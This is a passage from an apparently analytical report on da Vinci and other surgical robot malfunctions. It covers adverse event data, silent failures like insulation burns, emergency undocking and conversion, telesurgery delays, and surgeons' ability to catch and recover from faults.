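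These figures are dated, since they end before the da Vinci Xi went on sale in 2014. In *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) cover January 2015 to June 2025. They found 66,651 reports against an estimated 15.9 million operations, or 420 reports, 55 injuries and 3 deaths per 100,000 operations. Injuries made up about 13% of the reports, the same share as in the earlier period. This could mean that the robots are about as safe as they were, or only that hospitals and the manufacturer report in much the same way.

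Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had about 30 times the rate of reported injuries of the X and Xi, and about six times the rate of reported deaths. Gaps this large deserve investigation, but surgeons use the models for different operations, and people may report problems with a newer machine more readily.

### What each failure looks like from the console

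Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted the technical problems into five main types and a large group of others. The counts below are theirs, and the second column is inferred from how the equipment works. Some reports appear in more than one row.

| Type of failure | How it can come to light | Reports | Injury reports | Death reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical arcing, or damage to the cover over an instrument's tip | Sparks, if they are in view; otherwise a burn, or a hole found in the cover | 1,111 | 193 (17.4%) | 0 |
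| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | A visibly damaged instrument, a loose piece in the picture, or a later scan | 1,557 | 119 (7.6%) | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | The surgeon sees it directly | 275 | 18 (6.5%) | 0 |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | The instrument moves by itself, sticks, or fails to respond | 1,078 | 52 (4.8%) | 2 |
| System errors | The robot displays an error or stops | 536 | 23 (4.3%) | 1 |
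| Other, such as damaged cables and faulty power supplies | Varies | 5,092 | 55 (1.1%) | 1 |

System errors need the least vigilance from the surgeon, because the robot's software raises them when its safety checks detect a problem that the robot cannot correct. The surgeon then has to understand the error and decide whether to restart the robot or carry on without it.

Surgeons notice a black screen just as easily, and without a sensor, because they are already looking at it. Gradual blurring is less obvious.

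Unintended operation covers uncontrolled movement, instruments that switch on or off by themselves, jaws that stick open or closed, and instruments that the robot doesn't recognise. The argument for real control looks strongest for these failures, at least when the instrument is in the middle of the picture. It is weaker when an arm moves outside the picture or moves too fast. In a notice published by the French medicines agency, Intuitive Surgical (2023) warned of worn or broken ballscrews, the parts that drive an instrument in and out of the body, in six da Vinci systems. The resulting movement would usually cause injuries that needed little or no treatment beyond stitches, clips or a transfusion. In rare cases, it could damage a vital blood vessel or a solid organ and kill the patient. A surgeon who noticed such a movement immediately could still be too late to prevent the injury.

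Checking for faults earlier can help. In 2022 Intuitive found that an instrument for applying clips could move unexpectedly if one of its discs had not engaged properly with the robot. The FDA's recall record describes a manual self-test that the company sent to hospitals. Bedside staff can do it before the instrument enters the patient, when a sudden movement would harm nobody.

Some faults leave the instrument moving as the surgeon commands. Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive recalls surgical stapler reloads following patient death* reports a recall of cartridges for one of the da Vinci's staplers after incomplete staple lines failed to close blood vessels. Intuitive knew of four serious injuries and one death. The first sign a surgeon sees of such a fault may be bleeding, when the patient is already injured.

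Most problems come from instruments and accessories rather than the robot's arms and console. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, notes the same pattern in gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020. A robot can detect many faults in its arms because it has to measure their position to move them, but an ordinary pair of robotic scissors has no comparable way to detect a split in its insulation or a missing chip of plastic.

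### Pieces left behind

In almost all of the 1,557 reports of fallen pieces, the team interrupted the operation to look for them, so somebody had noticed during surgery that a piece was missing. The location of most breakages makes them easier to notice. In an earlier study summarised by Alemzadeh and colleagues, Friedman and colleagues examined 565 instrument failures reported in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 285 involved the instrument's wrist or tip, which the camera normally shows. Another 76 involved the shaft, much of which is usually out of view.

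But teams can search only for pieces they know about. In *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026) write that some fragments go unrecognised until a scan after the operation or a later review of the case, but they give no count. For this and related breakages, they cite only a 2016 case report and the MAUDE study by Alemzadeh and colleagues, in which nearly every team knew that a piece had fallen. So surgeons can miss a fragment, but there is no good estimate of how often they do.

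Manufacturers take seriously the possibility that a failure will go unnoticed. In December 2021 Intuitive began recalling a cannula reducer, an adapter that lets a narrow instrument pass through a wide tube, because its metal tip could come off. The recall appears in Health Canada's *Da Vinci Xi And X 12-8 Mm Cannula Reducer* notice. The American recall text, reproduced in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0702-2022*, warns that if nobody notices the missing tip, the patient may need another operation to remove it. A tip left in the body can cause scar tissue, a blocked bowel and chronic pain. Continuing the operation without the tip could also let electrical energy leak and damage tissue.

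Checking instruments is a better defence than watching the screen. Büdeyri and colleagues recommend inspecting the jaws each time an instrument comes out and again at the end of the case, and keeping a record of every part that can detach. The assistant and the nurses, who handle the instruments, do most of this.

### Burns outside the picture

Insulation failure is the best documented example of a silent failure on a teleoperated robot. Surgeons often use scissors that cut and seal tissue with high-frequency current. In the monopolar type, the current enters the body at the blades and leaves through a pad on the patient's skin. A disposable cover insulates the section behind the blades. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Tip Cover, Accessory* (2012) explains that this makes energy available only at the blades.

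If the scissors' cover or shaft has a hole, current can escape there and burn nearby tissue. The operation may look normal to the surgeon, who pressed the pedal deliberately and sees the scissors cutting in the right place. The camera is pointing at the blades, but the burn may be further back along the instrument, on a loop of bowel outside the picture. There may be no alarm, and better force feedback wouldn't reveal the burn because a burn doesn't pull on anything. The bowel may not leak until days later, when the patient develops a fever at home.

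Intuitive Surgical's *Urgent Medical Device Notification* (May 2013) told hospitals that certain versions of the company's monopolar scissors could develop tiny cracks near the end of the shaft after cleaning and sterilisation. It said that the cracks "may not be visible to the user" and could let current leak into the patient's tissue. Surgeons had been using the scissors for years, but the company found the cracks by accident, during a laboratory test of an unrelated design change.

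The recall covered about 132,441 instruments, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall 8 mm Monopolar Curved Scissors* (2013). Hospitals could keep using them while they waited for replacements, but the company told surgeons to watch for any tissue touching the shaft and to check the surroundings, including areas below or behind the camera that they would not normally see. This is sensible advice, but surgeons who follow it are mainly looking for burns that have already happened. If they find one during the operation, they may be able to repair it before the bowel leaks, which would limit the harm.

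Intuitive estimated the rate of possible incidents at 0.0024%, based on 26 complaints over five years whose connection to the cracks it could not rule out. It knew of only one complaint of an injury involving scissors that later turned out to be cracked, and laboratory tests found no leak from that instrument. So the cracks may have done very little damage. But people complain about an instrument only if they suspect it, so the rate can't show how often an invisible crack caused a burn that the surgeon blamed on something else.

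### Do silent failures do more harm?

In the table above, arcing and damaged tip covers, which a surgeon can easily miss, led to an injury in 17.4% of reports. System errors, which the robot detects, led to an injury in 4.3%. Silent failures may well be four times as harmful because surgeons can't catch them, but the reports can't establish this.

The main difficulty is that a silent failure may get into MAUDE only because it injured someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two faults each occur 10,000 times and injure 100 patients, and that hospitals report 90 of the injuries from each. One fault sets off an alarm, so staff also report 30% of its 9,900 harmless cases, or 2,970. The other is silent, and staff notice and report only 5% of its harmless cases, or 495.

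- For the fault with an alarm, injuries make up 90 of 3,060 reports, or 2.9%.
- For the silent fault, injuries make up 90 of 585 reports, or 15.4%.

The silent fault looks five times as harmful as the other, although the two are equally dangerous. The bias can also make a silent fault look safer than it is. If surgeons attribute most burns to their own dissection, hospitals will fail to report many of the injuries the fault causes.

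Unclear labels also make the injury rates hard to compare. Of the 536 reports of system errors, 468 were labeled "other" or had no type, so reporters had clearly marked only 68 as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Injuries make up 23 of those 68, or 34%. The same calculation gives 18% for arcing and damaged covers, where few reports lacked a clear type, and 46% for picture problems. This reverses the earlier order, so the failures that are easiest to notice now look the most harmful, but neither order is very reliable.

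Even with complete reporting, a difference in injuries could reflect what the fault does rather than whether the surgeon noticed it. Arcing can injure someone directly by sending heat into the body, whereas a robot that detects an error and stops may do no damage. The arcing category also includes faults that weren't silent, such as sparks in plain view and holes that staff found on inspection. Picture problems, which are hardly silent, led to an injury in a larger share of reports than unintended movement did.

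For the same reasons, the reports without an injury cannot all be counted as successes. In 918 reports of arcing or damaged covers, the reporter recorded no injury or death. In some of these cases, the surgeon may have seen a spark and changed the instrument. In others, the patient may have been lucky that the hole touched nothing important.

The share of reports that describe harm also depends heavily on which reports researchers include. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot*, trained software to sort MAUDE reports by whether the patient was harmed. In their set of 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, 46% described harm, compared with about 14% in the far larger set that Hsieh and Huang analysed. Their example of a harmful event is a surgeon who misread the anatomy and cut an artery, which is not a machine failure.

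In 1,019 cases, about 11% of all the malfunctions, people or software detected the problem before the operation started. Hospitals postponed 20 of these operations and did two without the robot. Staff presumably fixed or replaced the faulty part in most of the others. These are the clearest examples in the database of faults being caught in time, but the robot's start-up checks and the staff who set it up probably caught most of them, since the surgeon had not yet begun work at the console.

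### The failures that never reach MAUDE

Hospitals that keep their own records find many more malfunctions per operation than MAUDE contains. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated that 0.46 malfunctions were reported to MAUDE per 100 operations. In published series from individual hospitals, the rate ranged from 0.4% to 8% and averaged 3%. The two sources probably count different things, because a hospital may record every error message, while the manufacturer has to report only faults that could seriously hurt someone. If they counted the same things, MAUDE would contain only about one malfunction in six or seven.

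Reporting also varies with publicity. Of the 1,391 injury reports in the 14 years, the FDA received 938 in 2013, when the agency and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. When the researchers counted injuries and deaths by the date of the operation instead, the rate had been fairly steady since 2007. Many of the 2013 reports must therefore have concerned injuries from earlier years that somebody presumably knew about but nobody had reported to the FDA.

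More recent hospital figures are lower. Buffi, Piccolini and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and found malfunctions in 1.0%. Instruments failed about four times as often as the console or the patient cart. Malfunctions caused injuries in 0.01% of operations. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, a review, reports malfunction rates of 0.4% to 4.6%.

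These rates depend heavily on what counts as a malfunction. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (Abendstein, Prugger and colleagues, 2024) followed 295 women and transgender men who had their wombs removed with the Senhance robot at hospitals in Lithuania and Austria. It reports malfunctions in 10 operations (3.4%), though its abstract gives 12 (4.1%). This looks close to the older average of 3%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 6%. More importantly, the study counted a malfunction only when the robot stopped the surgery, so a burn from leaking current would not have qualified, however severe.

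The same study recorded problems that did not stop the operation. The robot's arms had limited motion in 75 cases and collided in 23. When the Senhance detects limited motion, it shows a warning on the surgeon's display. The bedside team usually dealt with collisions by adjusting the arms at the table. All the collisions and all but one of the limited-motion cases happened in Lithuania. Abendstein and colleagues suggest that a shared operating room may have left less space for the arms there. The two hospitals may also have differed in which problems they thought worth recording.

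Newer robots can produce far more errors than the da Vinci. The best evidence concerns Medtronic's Hugo, which has separate arm carts. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci*, a 2026 review of urological operations, includes a study in which technical failures occurred in 14% of Hugo operations and 0.5% of da Vinci operations. Another study recorded 20 malfunctions with Hugo and 4 with the da Vinci. Neither study reported that these failures had harmed a patient, and Medtronic addressed many of the problems with a software update in March 2024. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* describes a series of 132 operations in which surgeons noted 12 yellow and 5 red errors, with 8 of the 17 in the first nine operations. The colours are the robot's own warnings, so these counts exclude any faults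 it could not detect.

Robot logs cover far more operations but have the same blind spot. At a urology conference in 2025, Marco Paciotti of Humanitas University in Milan presented an analysis of Intuitive's records of every operation with a da Vinci X or Xi in 2022. According to Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, the robot generated at least one message that required troubleshooting in 2.45% of the 1,835,192 operations, or about 45,000. This is the most complete count of announced failures because logs don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to file a report. But they contain only what the robot can sense, so the other 97.55% of operations may include cracked insulation and lost fragments.

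These records are all selective. MAUDE contains what people noticed and chose to report, hospital series contain what staff wrote down, and the logs contain what the robot detected. Together, they still support the conclusions that robots signal many of their own faults, that surgeons can see most problems at the tip of the instrument, and that failures along the shaft or in the insulation can go undetected by both the robot and the surgeon. The surgeon has almost no real control over this last group during the operation, although the team may catch some of these faults by inspecting instruments before and after use.

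### What it would take to measure the catch rate

In the pooled figures from Buffi and colleagues, 1% of operations have a malfunction and 0.01% have an injury from one, so one malfunction in 100 hurts somebody. Surgeons did not necessarily catch the other 99%, because most malfunctions are probably harmless. The catch rate covers only dangerous malfunctions, and nobody has measured what share of malfunctions are dangerous, so it can't be calculated from these figures.

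| Share of malfunctions that were dangerous (invented) | Dangerous malfunctions | Patients injured | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The same published figures are consistent with surgeons catching nearly every failure or none at all. Unreported silent failures would lower the catch rate further. For example, another 100 injuries that nobody connected with the robot would lower the rate in the second row from 90% to 82%.

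To properly measure which failures surgeons notice, researchers would have to find failures without relying on the surgical team. Robot logs could show the faults that the machine detects and the exact time of each. To find the rest, technicians would have to check every instrument for damaged insulation and missing parts after every operation, whether or not anyone had complained. Researchers would also need to follow the patients for several weeks to find late injuries, with scans if a part was unaccounted for.

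Endoscope video would show what the surgeon could see, and operating-room video with sound would show whether the surgeon, the assistant or an alarm raised the problem first. Reviewers would then have to judge what would have happened after each fault if nobody had intervened, preferably without knowing how the patient fared. That judgment would be the weakest part of the study, because a surgeon who reacts quickly leaves little evidence of the harm they prevented.

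In a simulation, researchers could insert faults into a surgical robot, much as Alemzadeh, Leveson and colleagues did with the control software of the RAVEN II, and count how many the surgeons stopped. This would avoid the problem because the researchers would know exactly how many faults there were and what each would have done. However, surgeons who have agreed to take part may be looking out for faults. In ordinary practice a surgeon can do dozens of operations without encountering one, and Parasuraman and Manzey would expect complacency in those conditions. The faults would have to be rare, and hidden among many uneventful sessions, for the results to be a good guide to ordinary practice.

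A study of real operations would need roughly 100 dangerous failures to estimate a catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If one operation in 1,000 had such a failure, researchers would have to record about 100,000 operations. That is far more than a single hospital could provide, but surgeons worldwide perform about that many with da Vinci robots every ten days.

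## Whether a surgeon who notices can recover in time

When a robot fails during an operation, the surgeon is at a console, the instruments are inside the patient, and the robot's arms are in the way of anyone who needs to reach the patient quickly. Some faults need only a restart, but others require the team to remove the whole machine and finish by hand. How well the team handles the failure determines the last three steps of the catch rate, which are understanding the failure, acting in time, and having an action that works.

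### From the alarm to the open operation

Many faults stop the robot automatically, before anyone decides to stop it. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* explains how this works in the RAVEN II research robot. The robot's software checks the motor commands and sends a regular signal to a separate safety processor as long as they are safe. If a command would put too much current through a motor, the software stops sending the signal and the processor triggers an emergency stop, with the brakes on. The surgeon can also halt the arms by lifting a foot off a pedal.

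The team then has to work out which kind of error has occurred. Alemzadeh and colleagues distinguish recoverable system errors, which a manual restart can clear, from non-recoverable ones, which end the robotic part of the operation. The difference isn't always obvious at first. In some of the reports they studied, teams restarted the robot several times before giving up on it.

Many faults are easier to fix than this. *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system*, a report on a hospital's first bowel operations with the Hugo, describes two cases in which the robot failed to recognise an arm when staff switched it on. A restart fixed the problem in one case, and in the other the surgeon operated with three arms. *Institutional proficiency and learning curves in robotic-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* reports that most failures in a series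 of robotic chest operations came from the way the robot had been set up, and that surgical assistants at the bedside often resolved them. Malfunctions became more common later in the programme, when less experienced assistants joined.

If the robot can't continue, or the patient is in immediate danger, the team has to undock it. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people who work in robotic operating rooms, mostly surgeons and their assistants, to agree on how to do this. When there is time for an orderly sequence, it goes roughly as follows:

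1. The surgeon declares the emergency aloud and says which arms to remove. The others repeat this back and stop everything inessential.
2. The surgeon stops operating and names any arm that is holding a bleeding vessel closed.
3. Staff straighten the other instruments, release them from the tissue and take them out.
4. They detach the arms from the tubes, but leave the arm on the bleeding vessel until someone has controlled the bleeding with a hand-held instrument or through an open cut.
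5. They remove the last arm and push the cart away, and the surgeon scrubs and comes to the table.

If nobody can control the bleeding or the patient's heart has stopped, the surgeon orders the instruments removed at once. A trained assistant may then open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon has scrubbed.

The order matters because removing the wrong arm early could restart the bleeding, and moving the cart while an arm is attached could tear tissue. Some equipment guards against the second mistake. According to *Standardising robotic system setup*, another expert consensus, the patient cart won't drive away while any arm is docked. But one forgotten arm can then hold everyone up. If the power fails, staff need a hexagonal key to open an instrument's jaws by hand and a manual lever to move the cart.

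Surgical robots do lose power. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* surveyed 25 nursing staff at a Brazilian university hospital. Seven had encountered an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures and unstable systems. In 2026 Johnson & Johnson issued a safety notice about unexpected power shutdowns in one of its surgical robots, according to the device engineers' newsletter *J&J Power Failures, FDA Data Rules, and Top QMSR Hot Spots* (Synaptic Digest, 2026). The newsletter gives no confirmed cause or count of affected operations.

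Hospitals vary in how ready they are for emergency undocking. Of the 52 people on Ryan and colleagues' panel, 35 had been through at least one, but only 28 worked in a unit with a formal protocol for it. The panel's own protocol is untested, and the panel included only two anaesthetists and no scrub or circulating nurses, although nurses would carry out several of the steps.

### What teams did after real failures

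MAUDE reports often record how the team responded. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 334 restarts, 780 conversions to surgery without the robot, and 270 postponed operations. Some reports include more than one of these responses, so the three counts cover 1,104 reports, about a tenth of the total.

| Type of failure | Reports | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 231 (43.1%) | 330 (61.6%) | 133 (24.8%) |
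| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 53 (19.3%) | 145 (52.7%) | 94 (34.2%) |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 31 (2.9%) | 93 (8.6%) | 21 (1.9%) |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 3 (0.2%) | 38 (2.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Electrical arcing, or damage to a tip cover | 1,111 | 2 (0.2%) | 18 (1.6%) | 0 |
| Other malfunctions | 5,092 | 20 (0.4%) | 62 (1.2%) | 13 (0.3%) |
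| All reports, including those without a malfunction | 10,624 | 334 (3.1%) | 780 (7.3%) | 270 (2.5%) |

The failures that interrupt surgery are mostly ones that are easy to notice. System errors and picture problems make up 7.4% of the reports but 59% of the conversions. Teams rarely converted because of arcing or a damaged cover, partly because they can replace a faulty pair of scissors in a minute or two, and partly because a team that hasn't seen a burn has no reason to stop using the robot.

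Conversions are much more common in hospitals' own records than in MAUDE. In the published series that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected, surgeons converted an average of 0.9% of operations because of a failure (range 0.1% to 2.7%). MAUDE contains 630 conversions that followed a malfunction, or 0.036% of operations, about a twenty-fifth of the hospital average. That average may be too high for current robots, since all the series predate 2016. Ryan and colleagues put the rate of conversion for any reason, including difficult anatomy, at about 1%.

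### What a conversion is evidence of

On the most favourable reading, a conversion is oversight at its best, because the surgeon recognised that the robot was no longer safe to use, stopped using it and completed the operation another way. A person with only nominal control couldn't have done this. If 0.9% of patients would otherwise have been left attached to a robot that had stopped working, the surgeon is providing a great deal of protection.

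A sceptic would reply that converting after a non-recoverable error is not proof of vigilance, because the surgeon has very little to decide. The robot has already detected the problem and stopped itself, so somebody has to finish the operation without it.

Each reading is right about a different part of the catch rate. A conversion after a system error is almost no evidence that surgeons notice failures, because the robot detected the error. It is good evidence for the final step, that an effective action was available, provided the surgeon still has the skill to operate without the robot and the patient is unharmed. The best evidence that surgeons notice failures would be conversions in which the robot reported no error and the surgeon stopped using it because something looked wrong. The published counts don't separate these from other conversions.

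Conversions to open surgery can become less common without patients becoming safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Lucas and colleagues of 1,914 MAUDE reports from 2003 to 2009. Conversions became less common with experience and newer robots, but the number of injuries did not change and the number of deaths rose. The robots may have become more reliable while surgeons took on harder cases, or some surgeons may have persisted with the robot when they should have stopped.

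MAUDE report 2240665, which Alemzadeh and colleagues analyse, shows how persisting can go wrong. An electronic component failed during a robotic operation in the chest, causing a non-recoverable error. The team was inadequately trained for such technical problems and had poor troubleshooting procedures. The surgeon decided to carry on, working the camera by hand, instead of converting. The operation became very long, the gas that held the space open escaped, and the patient was injured.

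The surgeon in this case had full authority and the option to convert, and the robot had made the fault impossible to miss. The team misunderstood the fault and chose the wrong response, much as the operators did at Three Mile Island. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to several causes and only "possibly" fault the surgeon's decision. That seems fair, because someone who has never rehearsed a non-recoverable error is poorly placed to judge how long a workaround will take.

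There is little evidence on how patients fare after an emergency conversion. In the MAUDE figures, reporters labelled only 24 system errors as an injury or a death, so at least 306 of the 330 conversions (93%) had no such label. This bound is rough, because most system-error reports lack a clear label, and few people would report a longer scar or a slower recovery as an injury. Conversions may also be riskier near the heart or major vessels. Reports of conversion for any reason were three times as common per operation in a group made up mainly of heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery.

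Ryan and colleagues propose a registry of emergency undockings to fill this gap. They calculate that 20 hospitals, each doing 400 robotic operations a year, would have between 16 and 160 emergency undockings in two years, assuming a rate between 0.1% and 1%. Even 160 would be too few to show whether a better protocol improves patients' outcomes.

### How quickly teams can get the robot out of the way

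Real emergencies are so rare that most timings of surgeons' responses come from simulations. *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation in which 21 gynaecologists, some still in training, sat at a da Vinci console while a vessel in a dummy began to pump out red fluid. On average, they took 139 seconds from recognising the need to undock to starting open surgery. After a debriefing, teaching and a month's interval, they took 89 seconds. If a vessel bled at half a litre a minute, a hypothetical but serious rate, the patient would lose about 1.2 litres in 139 seconds and 0.7 litres in 89 seconds.

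The surgeons also left out critical actions. The median participant completed four of the seven before the training and five afterwards. They knew what the exercise was about, and the actors who played the rest of the team did as they were told.

Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, tested complete teams in Dresden. A few minutes into an apparently ordinary operation on a dummy, its heart stopped, and the team had to remove the robot and begin chest compressions. Six teams did this three times, half of them with a da Vinci Xi and half with a Hugo. The third run was unannounced and took place three to five months after the first two. The average time to the first compression fell from 58 seconds in the first run to 47 in the second and 32 in the third.

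Practice did not make undocking faster; it took about 30 seconds in the first two rounds and 33 in the last. Teams improved because they started sooner, after 7 seconds instead of 18, and wasted less time once the robot was clear. In the first round, only a third called for help outside the room or turned on the lights. With so few teams, some of the differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that the slow part of a recovery is realising what is happening and agreeing what to do.

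The robot's design also mattered. Undocking took an average of 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 with the Hugo, which has separate arm carts. The Hugo teams nevertheless began compressions just as quickly, and in five of nine runs they did so by starting while one or two empty arms were still attached. In six of the nine runs, undocking the Hugo also set off loud warning signals, which probably made instructions harder to hear.

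Other groups have found similar gains. Hübler and colleagues cite studies by Patki and by Huser, and Büdeyri and colleagues describe drills by Shah and colleagues.

| Simulation | What the researchers timed | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognising the emergency to starting open surgery | 139 s | 89 s |
| Hübler and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
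| Patki and colleagues | Time to resuscitation | 101 s | 48 s |
| Huser and colleagues | Time to resuscitation | 71 s | 25 s |
| Shah and colleagues | Undocking | 3 min | 40 s |

Delay can lead to errors, as can haste. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, describes 20 simulated conversions from robotic to open surgery during prostate removal. Training cut the conversion time by 55%, and the slower conversions had more errors. The lack of a set sequence of tasks contributed to 70% of the errors, and people getting in each other's way or losing sterility contributed to half.

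These times are probably optimistic. The same staff in Dresden had earlier taken 4.0 minutes to undock the da Vinci and 5.6 to undock the Hugo after real operations, when there was no hurry. Undocking in a real emergency would likely be faster than that but slower than the times above, because staff would hurry but would also have living tissue in the instruments' jaws. The robot also still works during a cardiac arrest, whereas after a machine failure the team may have to free an instrument by hand before undocking.

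A trained team can therefore reach the patient in one or two minutes. That is fast enough if an arm freezes or the screen goes black, as long as nothing is bleeding heavily, but far too slow if an arm moves suddenly. Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, corrupted the commands to one joint of a RAVEN II for 300 milliseconds every eight seconds. The arm jumped four times, and the robot's safety checks stopped it only on the fourth jump. Each jump lasted a few milliseconds, so an operator might miss it or mistake it for a slip of the hand. The researchers based this scenario on MAUDE reports, one of which describes a punctured artery.

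To make such jumps noticeable, Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues ran a simulated robot alongside the real one and had the controls push back on the surgeon's hand whenever the two were more than 3 millimetres apart. They did not test how surgeons responded. A push could prompt a surgeon to release the pedal before the next jump, but it would come too late to prevent the first. The researchers' earlier set of 2,146 experiments on the same robot did not test human recovery either, because they replayed a recorded movement instead of using a live operator.

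### When the surgeon is in another city

In remote surgery, or telesurgery, the console is in a different building from the patient, sometimes thousands of kilometres away. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, reports that it is still mostly a prospect in the United States, though companies are preparing for it. Chinese surgeons have done the most to test it.

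Distance adds delay. The surgeon's command has to reach the robot, and the picture of the result has to come back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip between cities 2,800 kilometres apart takes at least 28 milliseconds, and equipment and indirect routes add more. If an instrument starts to drift, the picture of the drift arrives late and so does the command to stop:

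distance moved before stopping = speed × (reaction time + round-trip delay)

Suppose a robot's arm drifts at 50 millimetres a second and the surgeon takes 0.3 seconds to react. If the surgeon is in the same room, the arm travels 15 millimetres before the surgeon responds. With a delay of 0.1 seconds between surgeon and robot, it travels 20. Most of that distance comes from the surgeon's reaction time, so a short delay makes the problem only a little worse.

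Researchers disagree about how much delay is tolerable. *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* concludes that operating remotely becomes difficult at delays of 150 milliseconds or more, although surgeons could still receive guidance from a distant expert at 200. Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, cite earlier research that surgeons don't notice delays under 200 milliseconds. Surgeons have operated with delays above 150 milliseconds. The review *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists a series of 29 patients with kidney tumours in which the total delay was about 176 milliseconds.

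Delays in recent trials stayed well below either figure. Tai and colleagues operated on 18 patients with kidney or prostate tumours from 450 to 2,200 kilometres away. On the slowest route, network, video coding and display delays totalled roughly 93 milliseconds. The surgeons completed all 18 operations remotely.

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial, which assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery. Of these, 63 went ahead with surgery. The network delay averaged 47.5 milliseconds on the longest route, 2,800 kilometres. All 32 remote operations succeeded, and none needed a local surgeon to take over. The only failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia and the hospital postponed the operation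 for three days.

None of the 32 operations needed a takeover, which is encouraging about the link's reliability but hardly tests recovery. The true takeover rate could still be as high as about 9%, and every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. A takeover might also have to be quick. Surgeons usually clamp a kidney's artery to remove part of the kidney, and in the remote group the clamp stayed on for a median of 16 minutes. If the link failed during that time, the kidney would be without blood while someone else took control.

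Engineers try to prevent this with spare connections. Tai and colleagues used three: a dedicated line, commercial broadband and a 5G network, with automatic switching between them. In *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions*, researchers repeatedly cut and restored one of two lines while 12 experienced surgeons operated on pigs. The system switched lines 175 times. The surgeons reported 15 abnormalities, none of which coincided with a switch. They noticed none of the interruptions, and didn't need to, because the system switched lines without them.

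A second line does not help if the fault is at the patient's end. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five remote operations between two sites in São Paulo about 5 kilometres apart. Near the end of the first, a prostate removal, a cable came loose beside the patient and the surgeon lost control of the robot, although the network was working perfectly. A surgeon at the bedside took over and finished the last ten minutes without trouble. During the fourth operation the power went out briefly, but a backup supply kept the robot running.

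In the Chinese trials, a local surgeon with a second console in the operating room was available to take over. This backup works if the connection fails, but if the robot fails, someone at the table must be able to do the operation by hand. An ordinary console surgeon can scrub in and do this, whereas a remote surgeon who notices the failure and knows exactly what to do still depends on another surgeon to do it. Artifon and colleagues required a bedside surgeon who could finish the operation alone, and they rehearsed the handover. However, they left the remote surgeon to judge when the delay or the picture had become unsafe, so the decision to hand over rested with the person most likely to have lost sight of the patient.

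## When the robot carries out a plan and the surgeon watches

A surgeon who steers a robot checks it constantly without trying to, because an instrument that does not follow the hand looks wrong. A surgeon who watches a robot carry out a plan has no hand movements of their own to compare with the robot's, and the robot may move smoothly and precisely to the wrong place. To detect such an error, the surgeon has to compare the robot's work with something that does not depend on the robot's own map, such as the patient's anatomy or a fresh X-ray.

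In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) examine the methods and displays that let surgeons monitor, verify and interrupt a robot. They conclude that engineers have put much less thought into these than into making robots more capable, although surgeons remain fully responsible for the results.

Much of the checking has to happen before the robot moves, when the surgeon approves the plan and the team confirms that the robot's map matches the patient's body. After that, the surgeon can usually only let the robot continue or stop it. How much the surgeon learns by watching depends on the machine. With the AquaBeam, the surgeon follows the water jet on live ultrasound and can see whether it is nearing tissue that should not be removed. With ROBODOC, the surgeon sees a cutter turning inside a thigh bone, and nobody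 can tell by eye that a cavity is two millimetres too far to one side. ROBODOC therefore holds the bone in a clamp and halts if the bone shifts. These safeguards protect the patient if the bone moves after the map has been matched to it, but they don't help if the match was wrong.

Many robots for spine and hip surgery leave more of the work to the surgeon, who drills through a guide that the robot holds or moves a cutter within limits that the robot enforces. These robots are not examples of supervised autonomy, but they rely on the same kind of map, and their adverse event reports show what happens when the map is wrong.

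### A screw that misses while the display shows it on target

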